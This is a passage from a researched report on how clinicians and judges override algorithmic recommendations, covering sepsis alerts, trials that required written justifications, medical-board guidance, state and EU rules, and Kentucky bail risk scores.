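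Override rates could help the defense. If doctors at a hospital override a certain alert 95% of the time and reviewers find most of those overrides appropriate, a plaintiff would find it difficult to argue that overriding it is negligent in itself. This evidence would serve the same purpose as the false discovery rate in a radiologist's trial, but it wouldn't excuse a doctor who never looked at the patient's chart.

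### Alerts from machine-learning models

Hospitals increasingly use models trained on patient data to predict which patients will become seriously ill. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (2026) finds that these predictions most commonly reach doctors as the same kind of interrupting pop-up. Many of these pop-ups warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

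The limited evidence suggests that clinicians disregard sepsis alerts about as readily as drug alerts. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from the widely used Epic Sepsis Model in 2023. Some staff may never have read the alerts, and others may already have been treating the patient, so an unacknowledged alert was not necessarily overridden. The low figure also reflects workload, not just the model's faults.

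Sepsis alerts also often arrive after the doctor already suspects the disease. The Epic model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but that fell to 53% when researchers used only data from before a clinician had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood. The model had partly learned to detect doctors' suspicion. This fits *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* (2024), in which clinicians said they dismissed the alert because the patient was already being evaluated, because it conflicted with their own assessment, or because it interrupted urgent work. Hospital clinicians in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* likewise rarely found sepsis pop-ups accurate or informative.

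Many hospitals let staff temporarily mute sepsis alerts to limit fatigue, but muting can make the alerts less useful. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) simulated muting with the second version of Epic's model, and the model's accuracy fell to 0.53, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Patients who develop sepsis often trigger false alarms early on, and muting those alarms can also silence the later warning that matters.

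Alerts from a learned model don't always get a low response. TREWS, a sepsis system that Johns Hopkins developed with nurses and intensive care doctors, was associated with fewer sepsis deaths in a trial at several hospitals. It differed from Epic's model in its training data, its definition of sepsis and the support hospitals gave it, so clinicians' involvement in its development may explain only part of its success.

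None of these sepsis studies tested whether requiring a reason changes how often clinicians dismiss an alert. The drug-alert evidence suggests that if a hospital added a compulsory menu of reasons to a sepsis pop-up that staff already found unhelpful, many would pick whichever answer closed it fastest. They might answer more carefully if the model were accurate enough that they seldom had to override it, but too few of the drug alerts were that accurate to test this.

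## Trials that made clinicians write a justification colleagues could see

Under accountable justification, doctors can reject a recommendation but must write a reason that colleagues will see in the record. It is a compromise between menus of override reasons, which doctors seldom expect anyone to read, and hard stops, which can delay treatment that a patient needs. Researchers have tested it in randomized trials, mostly with treatment guidelines rather than AI. These trials are the best evidence on whether doctors depart from advice less often when they have to explain themselves to their peers.

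### The prompt, screen by screen

*Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment of acute respiratory infections* (Persell, Friedberg and colleagues, 2013) describes a prompt that later trials adapted. The prompt appears when a doctor records that a patient has a cold, acute bronchitis or flu and orders an antibiotic, which is usually useless because viruses cause most of these illnesses. It gives a short reminder of the guideline. If the doctor cancels the order, nothing more happens.

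A doctor who still wants to prescribe ticks a box and types a reason in a free-text field. The alert warns that the reason will go into the patient's record, where other clinicians can see it, and that if the doctor leaves the field empty, the record will state "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given."

With this default line, a doctor can still override without explaining why, but colleagues will be able to see that no explanation was given. A patient's lawyer could see it too, and would probably find it useful as evidence.

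Persell and colleagues expected the prompt to work in several ways. It would remind doctors what their profession considers correct, put their reputation at stake through the visible record, and make prescribing take more effort than not prescribing. People also tend to regret a harmful action more than a harmful failure to act, which favors cancelling the order. The software suppressed the alert for patients with certain other conditions, such as heart failure, that might give doctors good reason to depart from the guideline.

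### Antibiotics for colds, bronchitis and flu

Daniella Meeker and colleagues published the main trial of this prompt in 2016. It covered 248 clinicians at 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles and lasted 18 months. The researchers randomly assigned each practice to receive none, one, two or all three of the following:

- accountable justification, as described above
- suggested alternatives, an alert that listed treatments other than antibiotics but did not ask for a reason
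- peer comparison, a regular email telling clinicians whether they were among the tenth of their peers who prescribed the fewest unnecessary antibiotics

The table shows how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics for illnesses that did not warrant them. The last column compares the fall in each group's prescribing rate with the fall in the control group's. The range of plausible values is in brackets.

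| | At the start | After 18 months | Extra fall compared with control (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.1% | 13.1% | |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 (2.9 to 9.1) |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 (1.6 to 6.9) |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 (−0.1 to 7.8) |

Unnecessary prescribing fell by 18 percentage points in the practices that received the justification prompt, but it also fell by 11 points in practices that received none of the three interventions. Clinicians in that control group had volunteered for a study of their prescribing and taken a short course on the guidelines, and unnecessary prescribing was already declining. If the justification group had followed the same path as the control group, its rate would have ended at about 12%. The prompt seems to have lowered it to 5%, removing more than half of the unnecessary prescriptions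 that would have remained.

The trial provides less evidence about the effect of writing itself, because the control group saw no alert. The 7-point effect of justification therefore combines the guideline reminder, the interruption, the typing and the audience. Suggested alternatives had no statistically significant effect, but their estimated effect was only 2 points smaller than that of justification, and the ranges for the two estimates overlap considerably. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the duty to write made the difference.

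*Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (Persell, Doctor and colleagues, 2016), an earlier pilot, tested the same three interventions on 28 clinicians at one Chicago clinic. Unnecessary prescribing fell from 24.7% to 5.2% in a year, whether or not clinicians received an intervention, and the control group's improvement may have hidden any effect. The odds of an unnecessary prescription were almost the same with the justification prompt as without it (odds ratio 0.98, where 1 means no difference). Clinicians may have improved because they knew researchers were watching, or because colleagues in the same clinic influenced one another. With only 46 unnecessary prescriptions in the year, the pilot could have missed even a halving of the odds.

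Doctors could also have avoided the prompt by recording a different diagnosis, such as sinusitis, for which an antibiotic may be appropriate. The pilot looked for this and found no sign of it. Similarly, a doctor who can change what goes into an AI system may be able to avoid a recommendation without overriding it.

### After the prompts stopped

The researchers followed the clinicians in the main trial for another year after ending the interventions. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports that unnecessary prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% in the justification group and fell from 14.2% to 11.8% in the control group. The gap shrank from about 8 points to less than 2 and was no longer statistically significant. Among clinicians who had received the peer comparison emails, the rate rose from 4.8% to 6.3% but remained significantly lower than in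 the control group.

The researchers suggest that clinicians quickly noticed when the prompts disappeared, whereas the emails may have led them to see themselves as careful prescribers. If so, the requirement to write a justification changed doctors' behavior while it was in force more than it changed their beliefs.

A later trial, which used alerts with a default line to discourage unnecessary tests in older patients, had mixed results on this point. HealthDay's *Doctor 'Alert' Warnings Helped One Health System Reduce Unnecessary Tests* quotes the alert for PSA, a blood test for prostate cancer: "You are ordering a test that no guideline recommends." After 18 months, unnecessary PSA tests had fallen by 9% and unnecessary urine tests in women by nearly 6%. HealthDay's *Effect of behavioral intervention on reducing care overuse in seniors not sustained* (2025) reports that a year after the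 alerts ended, the effect on urine tests had lasted but the effect on PSA tests had not. Some habits may therefore persist after the rule that created them ends, though it isn't clear why this one did.

### An opioid trial without the default line

*Effect of Different Interventions to Help Primary Care Clinicians Avoid Unsafe Opioid Prescribing* (Kraemer, Althouse and colleagues, 2022) tested a milder version at 48 primary care practices in Pennsylvania and Utah. The patients had new back pain, joint pain, headache or a similar complaint, and had not received an opioid in the past year. When a clinician ordered one, an alert recommended safer choices. At some practices, the clinician also had to type a justification and was told that it would be visible in the record. But the committees that oversaw the health systems' software asked the researchers not to have the record state that a clinician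 had given no justification, so clinicians who wrote nothing had no embarrassing note added to the record.

| | Patients prescribed an opioid at the first visit |
|---|---|
| Guideline alert only (control) | 4.2% |
| Alert and justification | 3.6% |
| Alert and peer comparison emails | 2.6% |
| Alert, justification and emails | 1.9% |

Justification appears to have helped a little, but the evidence is weak. In a simple comparison of patients, the odds of an opioid prescription were significantly lower with justification. However, the researchers had randomized whole practices, and the share of these patients prescribed an opioid ranged from none to nearly one in ten across practices. Once Kraemer and colleagues accounted for differences between practices, the odds were 26% lower with justification, but the true effect could plausibly have been from a 54% reduction to an 18% increase. Peer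 comparison lowered the odds by a statistically significant 40%.

The two trials differed in too many ways to show that the antibiotic prompt worked because of its default line and the opioid prompt failed without one. The opioid trial's control group also saw the guideline alert, so the comparison measured only the added effect of requiring a written justification. That makes it a better test of writing than the antibiotic trial, but it also made a benefit harder to show. Clinicians were prescribing opioids to only 3.1% of these patients, when the researchers had expected 15% to 20%, and the remaining prescriptions may have been the ones doctors felt surest about. The plausible range for the opioid prompt's effect also includes one about as large as the effect on antibiotics. A trial that randomly assigned practices to the same prompt with or without the default line could settle whether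 that line matters.

Across all four groups, clinicians went ahead with 394 of the 447 opioid orders (88%) that triggered the alert, and they opened the list of other treatments only 13 times. Kraemer and colleagues suspect that most had considered the alternatives before placing the order. The prompts could still have discouraged some orders in advance, because clinicians knew which version their practice had. If a clinician avoided a prompt by not placing an order, a log of overrides would not show it.

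### What clinicians wrote

Brown, Zelch and colleagues collected 560 justifications from three pilot studies at Chicago clinics for *A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions* (2022). The prompts discouraged opioids, risky drug combinations in older patients, and unnecessary tests. All the prompts used a default line.

Clinicians wrote a reason in 64% of encounters. In the rest, they left a default line in the record stating that they had given none, which a substantial minority apparently did not find very embarrassing. They responded to 76% of the opioid alerts but only 21% of the alerts about unnecessary tests.

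The average justification was 29 characters long, or about five words. Many named only a symptom or diagnosis, such as "anxiety". Others were stock phrases like "benefits outweigh risk", and one clinician wrote only that they were covering for another doctor. Some gave reasons a colleague could check. One doctor explained that a patient's kidney disease ruled out common anti-inflammatory painkillers, so the patient would take a short course of the opioid until an evaluation. Another wrote that they were controlling a patient's pain until a specialist could give a spinal injection.

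Three physicians rated whether each reason showed that the decision was clinically appropriate. They judged 29% of the reasons appropriate and 6% inappropriate, and could not tell for the other 65%. For new opioid prescriptions, they could not tell in 78% of cases. The raters saw only the justification, not the rest of the patient's notes, so an uncertain rating doesn't mean the doctor was wrong.

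These entries seem more routine than thoughtful, but better than the random letters that doctors in Riyadh typed to dismiss drug alerts, since most at least concern the patient. Colleagues are supposed to be able to use them to judge the decision, but they contain too little detail for that. The doctors who wrote them may have written more elsewhere in the notes, or assumed that colleagues would never look.

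Clinicians give far fewer reasons when giving one is optional. Viswanadham, Belli and colleagues (2025), in *When Nudges Don't Budge*, studied alerts at a New York health system that advised doctors to ease diabetes treatment in older patients. The alerts appeared 67,412 times, and clinicians left a comment on about 1% of them. In 308 comments, clinicians disagreed with the guideline, often because the patient was doing well on the current drugs. In another 125, they said that a different doctor managed the patient's diabetes, a fault in the alert that the hospital could fix.

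A hospital that wants to learn where its AI goes wrong therefore faces a trade-off. Optional comments may come from very few of the doctors who disagree, while compulsory ones may include hundreds of entries like "anxiety". Brown and colleagues recommend reading the entries early and using the good ones to correct the alert, for example by suppressing it for patients with a diagnosis that doctors keep giving as their reason. Doctors would then have fewer pointless prompts to answer, and might take more care over the rest.

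### Prompts that an algorithm triggers

Two trials have combined accountable justification with an algorithm that selects patients. *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) studied 562 patients with advanced cancer whom an algorithm had identified from their health records. For one group, the software ordered a consultation with a palliative care specialist, who treats symptoms and helps patients plan their care. Oncologists could opt out, but the system asked them to give a justification. In this group, 44% of patients had a consultation, compared with 8% under usual care.

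The trial shows that this kind of prompt can push doctors to do more as well as less. But the software had already placed the order, which could have produced much of the increase even if doctors could have opted out without explaining why.

The other trial, mPROVEN, uses a machine-learning model. Gellad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)*, set out its design. Every week, the model uses patients' health records to estimate their risk of an opioid overdose in the next three months. The researchers randomly assigned 181 primary care practices in a health system based in Pittsburgh to three arms:

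| Arm | What clinicians see for high-risk patients |
|---|---|
| Usual care | Nothing new |
| Flag only | A note in the record that the patient is at elevated risk |
| Flag and prompts | The same note, a prompt to prescribe naloxone, and requests to justify risky opioid prescriptions |

The prompt for naloxone, which reverses an opioid overdose, has "prescribe" already selected. The justification prompts appear when a clinician starts a new opioid, orders a high dose, or combines an opioid with a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative that makes an overdose more likely. Clinicians can dismiss a justification prompt without writing anything, but it returns at the next visit where it applies. Writing a justification stops the prompt for three months, which gives clinicians a practical incentive to write something, though not necessarily something useful.

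The main analysis covers 798 patients enrolled between March and May 2025. Each patient scores one point for having naloxone, one for avoiding a high opioid dose and one for avoiding the dangerous combination. Gellad and colleagues expect results by mid-2027.

The trial's third arm combines the justification prompts with the naloxone prompt, so even a clear success won't show whether writing a reason changed what doctors did. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed the share of patients with naloxone would rise from 12% under usual care to 20.7% with the flag and prompts. They expected much smaller gains on dose (from 90% to 92.7%) and on the combination with sedatives (from 94% to 95.3%). About two-thirds of the expected improvement would therefore come from naloxone, which doctors can prescribe without writing a justification.

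Looking at the parts of the score separately will help only a little. The justification prompts target dose and drug combinations, so those results could be compared between the flag-only arm and the arm with prompts. But the assumed difference on dose is 1.4 percentage points, or about four patients in an arm of roughly 266, which could easily be chance. Even a large difference could come from the warning in the prompt rather than the request to write. Isolating the effect of writing would take another arm in which clinicians saw the same warnings but were not asked to write a justification.

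The trial also doesn't measure whether doctors were right to override. The model estimates a patient's risk, and the advice about doses comes from existing guidelines. A doctor who knows that the model has overestimated a patient's risk might have good reason to prescribe a higher dose, but doing so would lower the patient's score just as a careless prescription would.

### Whether the same pressure would suppress justified dissent

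Doctors in the antibiotic trial were usually wrong to depart from the guideline, so a prompt that made them depart from it less often was good for patients. AI recommendations can be wrong much more often than that guideline. When they are, requiring doctors to explain their overrides might discourage the ones that patients need.

How much this matters depends on what share of overrides are mistaken. Suppose that a prompt halves correct and mistaken overrides alike, and that a mistaken override does as much harm as a missed AI error.

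| | Accurate AI | Less accurate AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that are wrong, out of 1,000 | 50 | 200 |
| Mistaken overrides, before and after the prompt | 100 → 50 | 100 → 50 |
| Justified overrides, before and after the prompt | 40 → 20 | 160 → 80 |
| AI errors that doctors miss, before and after | 10 → 30 | 40 → 120 |
| Total wrong decisions, before and after | 110 → 80 | 140 → 170 |

The same prompt prevents 30 wrong decisions with the accurate AI and causes 30 with the less accurate one. On these assumptions, the prompt helps only if more than half of the overrides were mistaken. Unnecessary antibiotics easily meet that condition, but the brain-bleed flags in the US teleradiology network probably would not, because most were apparently false alarms.

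However, a prompt might not deter all overrides equally. Typing a sentence takes about the same effort whether or not the doctor is right, but it should mainly embarrass doctors who have no good reason. If embarrassment is the main deterrent, mistaken overrides should fall by more than justified ones. Suppose the prompt still halved mistaken overrides of the less accurate AI but removed only a tenth of the justified ones. Wrong decisions would then fall from 140 to 106.

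The short entries that Brown and colleagues collected offer some support for this, since the effort of writing five words is unlikely to deter anyone by itself. Doctors with a specific reason, such as a patient's kidney disease, could state it quickly and go ahead. But the entries come only from doctors who went ahead, so they leave out any who had a good reason and gave up anyway.

There is also reason to expect a prompt to be less selective with AI than with guidelines. Doctors generally know why a guideline advises against antibiotics and which patients are exceptions, so they can explain a real exception. An AI may give no reason for a doctor to rebut. In the thyroid case, the endocrinologist may be confident about what the ultrasound shows and still struggle to explain in a sentence why the AI is wrong. A correct override could then look weaker in writing than it was. If colleagues also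 assume that the AI is usually right, the doctor has more reason to worry about what they will think.

The wording of the prompt probably matters as well. The antibiotic alert told doctors that their choice went against the guideline before asking for a reason. Introducing an AI recommendation in the same way would give it the authority of a guideline, whether or not it deserved it, whereas also stating how often the AI is wrong might make it easier to disagree. The mPROVEN alerts link to a page explaining the model's error rates and limitations, but clinicians in both arms with alerts have access to such information, so the trial can't show what difference it makes.

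None of these trials gave clinicians advice that the researchers knew to be wrong, so the idea that requiring a visible justification may discourage correct overrides is a reasonable inference, not a finding. It could be tested safely on past cases with known diagnoses, which Bernstein and colleagues used when they gave radiologists false AI results. Researchers could make some recommendations wrong, require half of the doctors to write a visible reason for overriding, and count each group's correct and mistaken overrides.

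## Medical boards, statutes and hospital policies on recording disagreement with AI

Researchers decided what doctors had to write in the antibiotic and opioid trials, but in ordinary practice that is set by licensing boards, the law and hospital policy. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) represents 71 US boards that license and discipline physicians, and its delegates adopted guidance on AI in April 2024. The guidance is nonbinding, according to JD Supra, but the boards can act against physicians without waiting for a patient to sue.

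### What medical boards expect physicians to write

FSMB's *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) holds physicians responsible for how they use AI and for any harm that results. A physician who departs from an AI's recommendation should "document the rationale behind the deviation" and be ready to defend it if the patient does badly. A physician who follows the recommendation should also "be prepared to provide a rationale". Following it without a reason may fall below the standard of care, even if the patient does well.

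According to the FSMB, physicians should record their reasons for overriding an AI recommendation, but need only have reasons for following one. The FSMB also wants the record to show how the physician used the AI's output in either case, which narrows the difference in paperwork. Physicians may not simply ignore an output once they have it, so the guidance rules out undocumented overrides, which one physician in Mansi and Riedl's study considered harmless.

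FSMB also suggests that a physician's reason for disagreeing with an AI should generally be that following it "would not uphold the standard of care." This test could be hard to meet in the thyroid case, because another competent doctor might reasonably biopsy the flagged nodule. If both choices are acceptable, the endocrinologist can't say that following the AI would be substandard, only that it would be unnecessary. Read strictly, the guidance would make the AI's choice the default whenever two options are reasonable. FSMB probably didn't intend that, and the word "generally" leaves room for other reasons, but a cautious physician might not rely on it.

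The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) expects physicians to give a "reasonable interpretation" of how an opaque AI reached its answer, and of why following or ignoring that answer meets the standard of care. They don't have to explain step by step how the AI got there. If an AI gives only a risk score, the physician's interpretation may be little more than a guess, which a lawyer can easily attack if it is in the patient's record. FSMB also wants hospitals to give physicians reports on how well each tool performs. Those reports could supply the kind of error rates that made mock jurors more lenient toward radiologists.

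The FSMB reports that medical boards based 6% of their disciplinary actions between 2015 and 2019 on inadequate records, though that figure covers all kinds of medical records and predates most clinical AI.

### Nurses who need a doctor's approval

Nurses often have less freedom than physicians to override AI recommendations. In June 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported on Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento (summarized in Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*). An alert indicated that one of her patients had sepsis, but Beebe was sure it was wrong because it had not accounted for the patient's leukemia, which can disturb the same blood counts that suggest an infection.

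Hospital rules required nurses to follow a protocol once the alert flagged a patient. Beebe, a nurse, could override it only with a doctor's approval, and said she could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood as the protocol required, and the alert turned out to be incorrect.

In the simple model of the choice, such a policy makes overriding very unattractive. A nurse who follows the protocol has little to fear even if the alert is wrong, so suppose the nurse's loss from that mistake is 20 units. The loss from a wrong override is 100, and finding a doctor to approve an override takes 10 units of effort. The nurse would need to be about 92% sure that the alert was wrong before overriding it. If the hospital promised not to discipline nurses for honest mistakes, and the loss from a wrong override fell to 20, the threshold would still be 75%. It would fall to 50% only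 if the hospital also stopped requiring approval.

The approval rule does let a doctor catch a nurse's mistake or support a correct objection. The AI Incident Database (2026) describes a reported case at a Nevada hospital, where a nurse objected that fluids prompted by a sepsis alert could dangerously overload the patient, and a physician ordered a different treatment. This worked because a physician was available and willing to listen. On a busy night, a nurse may find it quicker to take the blood than to seek a doctor's approval.

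These accounts come from nurses and don't show how often hospitals discipline anyone for an override. Beebe was also a representative of the California Nurses Association, which later sponsored a bill on the subject.

### California's vetoed protection for overrides

The union sponsored that bill, AB 2575, with the California Federation of Labor Unions, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). The April 2026 version, according to an analysis for the California Legislature, would have required employers to tell health workers that they could override a decision support system when, in their own judgment and within their scope of practice, the patient's care required it. It would have barred employers from retaliating against a worker based solely on an override or solely on the worker's reliance on the system, and it would have allowed workers to complain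 to the state's Labor Commissioner.

The version of the bill summarized by CalMatters would also have barred developers and other defendants from arguing that a worker's failure to override the system was a "superseding cause", a later event that relieves the defendant of liability for the harm.

In Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575 rage against the machine*, David Simon of the California Hospital Association objected that the bill would shield clinicians from "remedial actions" when their overrides harmed patients. Liz Ortega, the bill's author, replied that nurses would still have to meet the standard of care. The word "solely" in the April version supports Ortega, since a hospital could still have disciplined a nurse for careless treatment, though someone would have had to decide whether a particular override was careless.

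Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 30, 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), by the physician Azra Bihorac, reports that he did so because he did not think the Labor Commissioner had the expertise to settle questions about clinical standards. Newsom did not discuss the limit on developers' defenses in his veto message, so his view of it is unknown.

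Newsom did sign AB 1979, which requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgment when they use decision support. It also bars AI from independently performing work that the law reserves for licensed professionals. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and licensing boards will enforce it, according to Paubox's *California bill would bar AI from replacing licensed clinical judgment*. A nurse in Beebe's position could argue that a threat of discipline interferes with independent judgment, but the law lacks the specific protection against retaliation that AB 2575 offered.

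### Laws that require review but not reasons

Other states have required clinicians to check what AI produces. Texas's Senate Bill 1188, passed in 2025, lets clinicians use AI to recommend a diagnosis or treatment if they review the records it creates, and they must tell patients that they used it. An Illinois law from the same year bars therapists from letting AI generate treatment plans without their review and approval. A clinician could satisfy either review requirement by reading and accepting every output, and neither law requires clinicians to give a reason when they disagree with the AI.

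Some laws cover insurers instead. Colorado's HB26-1139, signed in 2026, requires human oversight of important coverage decisions, according to Colorado Senate Democrats' *Polis Signs Bill to Strengthen AI Guardrails in Healthcare*.

States have been slower to change who pays when AI causes harm. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) found that many had introduced bills on the subject by mid-2026 but none had passed one that year. The U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act*, drafted in 2025, would protect health professionals' judgment when they override AI. Holland & Knight (2026) reported in May that Congress had passed no significant law on AI in health care.

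### The federal non-discrimination rule

A federal regulation, 45 CFR 92.210, bars health organizations that receive federal money from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools", a category that includes paper flowcharts as well as AI. These organizations must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use traits such as race, sex or age as inputs, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination. The ban took effect in July 2024 and the other two duties in May 2025.

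The regulation doesn't tell doctors to record their disagreements. The US health department's *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (HHS Office for Civil Rights, 2025) lists having staff "override and report" potentially discriminatory decisions as one measure a hospital may choose. Hospitals could instead train staff, audit the tool or tell patients about it.

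The letter's example of pulse oximeters shows how such a policy could support an override. These devices can overestimate blood oxygen in patients with darker skin, so a reading may look safe when the patient needs urgent care. A hospital can train staff to consider other signs of breathing trouble. A nurse who then disregards a reassuring reading is following hospital policy and can give that as the reason in the chart. If the nurse also reports the override, the hospital can learn whether the device keeps misleading staff, a pattern it might otherwise miss because the notes are scattered across patients' charts.

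Section 92.210 remained in force in late 2026. In October 2025, a federal court struck down parts of the wider regulation to the extent that they extended sex discrimination to cover gender identity. The Federal Register (2026) does not list section 92.210 among the affected provisions, and HHS announced in June that it would keep enforcing the regulation's other protections. But HHS later changed a related rule. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) reports that the department no longer uses disparate impact, meaning harm to one group from a policy that looks neutral, to establish discrimination under Title VI, the 1964 civil rights law on race and national origin. Section 92.210 rests on a different law, but that law's ban on race discrimination comes from Title VI. The change could therefore make it harder to challenge an algorithm that harms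 one racial group without using race as an input, though its effect on section 92.210 is unclear.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties on developers and users of "high-risk" systems, including many used in medicine and policing. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and "disregard, override or reverse" an output. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to give overseers the training, authority and support they need, and to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

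Neither article requires the overseer to write down a reason for overriding or guarantees every staff member the power to override. A hospital could make a doctor the official overseer of a sepsis alert and still require nurses to get the doctor's approval before overriding it, so a policy like the one Beebe described might well comply.

When an AI system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 of the EU AI Act bars anyone from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. One person can reject a match alone, so the rule should make people more willing to do so. It may not lead them to record useful reasons, though, because the act's preamble suggests that an automatic log of the two checks could be enough.

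The second person catches more mistakes if they judge independently of the first. Suppose each checker would wrongly accept 20% of false matches. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept only 4%. But two people looking at the same pair of similar faces will often make the same mistake, and the second may defer to the first. If the second always went along with the first, the rate would stay at 20%.

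EU or national law can exempt law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum uses from the two-person rule as disproportionate. Article 26 separately requires police who search recorded footage for a face to document each use in the case file, and forbids them from relying solely on the match to make a decision that legally harms someone. Detroit's police rule also requires officers to do more work before they act on a match.

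None of these oversight duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review. Stand-alone systems, including biometric ones, must now comply from December 2, 2027, and AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2, 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

### Liability that shifts toward developers

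The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies sooner, to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so a patient injured by a defective AI can claim compensation from the developer without proving carelessness. The patient must still show that the product was defective and caused the injury, but a court can order the developer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the developer refuses.

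Two of the directive's provisions matter especially for professionals who follow bad advice. A developer can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person, and it can't pay less because someone else's mistake contributed to the harm. A license like the one that helped the developer in *Sampson v. HeartWise* would therefore not protect a developer from a patient's claim. A developer also couldn't avoid payment because a doctor failed to override its system, much as AB 2575 would have provided in California.

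Under the directive, patients can still sue doctors for negligence under national law, and a developer that has paid compensation may be able to recover part of it from the doctor. But many patients may prefer to sue the developer if they don't have to prove carelessness.

This shift could make doctors less willing to override. The developer may share liability when a doctor follows a wrong recommendation, but the patient can blame only the doctor for rejecting a correct one, because the software worked properly. If the directive reduced the doctor's penalty for wrongly following the AI from 100 to 70 units and left the penalty for wrongly overriding it at 100, a doctor minimizing the expected penalty would override only when the AI's chance of being wrong exceeded about 59%, up from 50%. Developers may also make their systems flag more cases, for the same reason that drug-alert vendors are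 reluctant to remove warnings, which would give doctors more false alarms to reject.

### The rules compared

| Rule | Who must write | For which choice | Who reads it | If they do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSMB guidance | Physician | A reason for overriding, and a note of how they used the output in either case | Potentially a medical board | Possible discipline, though the guidance sets no penalty |
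| Texas SB 1188 | Nobody has to give a reason, but the clinician must review AI-created records | Neither | Not applicable | No penalty for leaving out a reason |
| 45 CFR 92.210 | Nobody, unless the hospital chooses override reports | Overriding, if the hospital asks | The hospital, and potentially federal investigators | Depends on hospital policy |
| EU two-person check (from December 2027) | Two trained people confirm the match, and a log may record it | Following | Potentially regulators | Nobody may act on the match |
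| UC Davis sepsis policy, as Beebe described it | Nurse needs a doctor's approval, not necessarily in writing | Overriding | The doctor | The nurse must follow the protocol |

The effect of most of these rules on overriding is unknown. The EU's oversight duties and California's AB 1979 have not taken effect, so nobody can have measured what they do in practice. FSMB's guidance and the federal non-discrimination rule are older, but neither the guidance nor the health department's letter includes figures on how often clinicians override AI, or how often they are right to. The UC Davis policy apparently changed one decision, since Beebe followed an alert she believed was wrong, but we can't tell from one nurse's account how often that happens.

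## Kentucky judges who had to give a reason for departing from a risk score

In June 2011, Kentucky introduced a comparable rule for judges' bail decisions, and court records make it possible to measure its effect. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home to await trial, and may require a payment first. A defendant who can't pay this money bail stays in jail without having been convicted.

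Kentucky judges usually decide bail over the phone in a few minutes (Albright 2025, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*). A court employee called a pretrial officer interviews the defendant, works out a risk level and calls the judge. In 2011 the officer used a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions worth up to 24 points. A score of 0 to 5 meant a low risk that the defendant would miss court or be arrested again, 6 to 13 a moderate risk, and 14 or more a high risk. For example, a defendant with another case pending (7 points), a past misdemeanor conviction (2), no verified local address (2) and a history of drug abuse (2) would score 13, which is moderate. A past felony conviction would add one point and make the same defendant high risk. State officials had used statistics on past cases to design the checklist, but it was far simpler than a modern AI model.

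Before June 2011, officers could choose whether to tell judges a defendant's risk level, and the level came with no recommendation. The new law required officers to report the level during the call. It also recommended release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, and made no recommendation for high-risk ones. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but before the law, judges had granted release without money bail in only 32% of cases.

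A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason. Smith (2026) reports in *Requiring Written Bail Determinations* that the law called for written documentation, but judges would just write or say "flight risk" or "danger". Albright likewise reports that a few words to the officer on the phone were enough.

### Why a recommendation might change a judge's decision

Albright compares two theories. In the first, a recommendation affects judges only by giving them information about the defendant's risk. In the second, it also makes the consequences of some mistakes less serious for the judge, who can point out that the legislature recommended release. Albright calls this a reduction in "liability", meaning public blame and lost elections rather than lawsuits, from which US judges are generally immune.

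The public can see a judge's mistake when a released defendant commits a crime, but it can't see when a judge has jailed someone by mistake, because nobody can find out whether that person would have behaved well if released.

Albright's model, a relative of the simple threshold model for overriding AI, compares the expected cost of each choice to the judge. Let D be the chance that the defendant stays in jail if the judge sets money bail, and cD the cost to the judge if that happens. Let M be the chance that the defendant misses court or faces a new arrest if released without money bail, and cM the cost to the judge of that outcome. The judge sets money bail when

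D·cD < M·cM.

Suppose that half of defendants given money bail stay in jail, and that the judge counts each such case as 10 units of harm. Setting money bail then has an expected harm of 5 units. If the blame for a bad release is 100 units, the judge sets money bail whenever the risk of misconduct is above 5%. If the recommendation halves the blame to 50, the judge does so only when the risk is above 10%. With the recommendation, a defendant with an 8% risk would go home without paying, even though the judge's opinion of the defendant had not changed.

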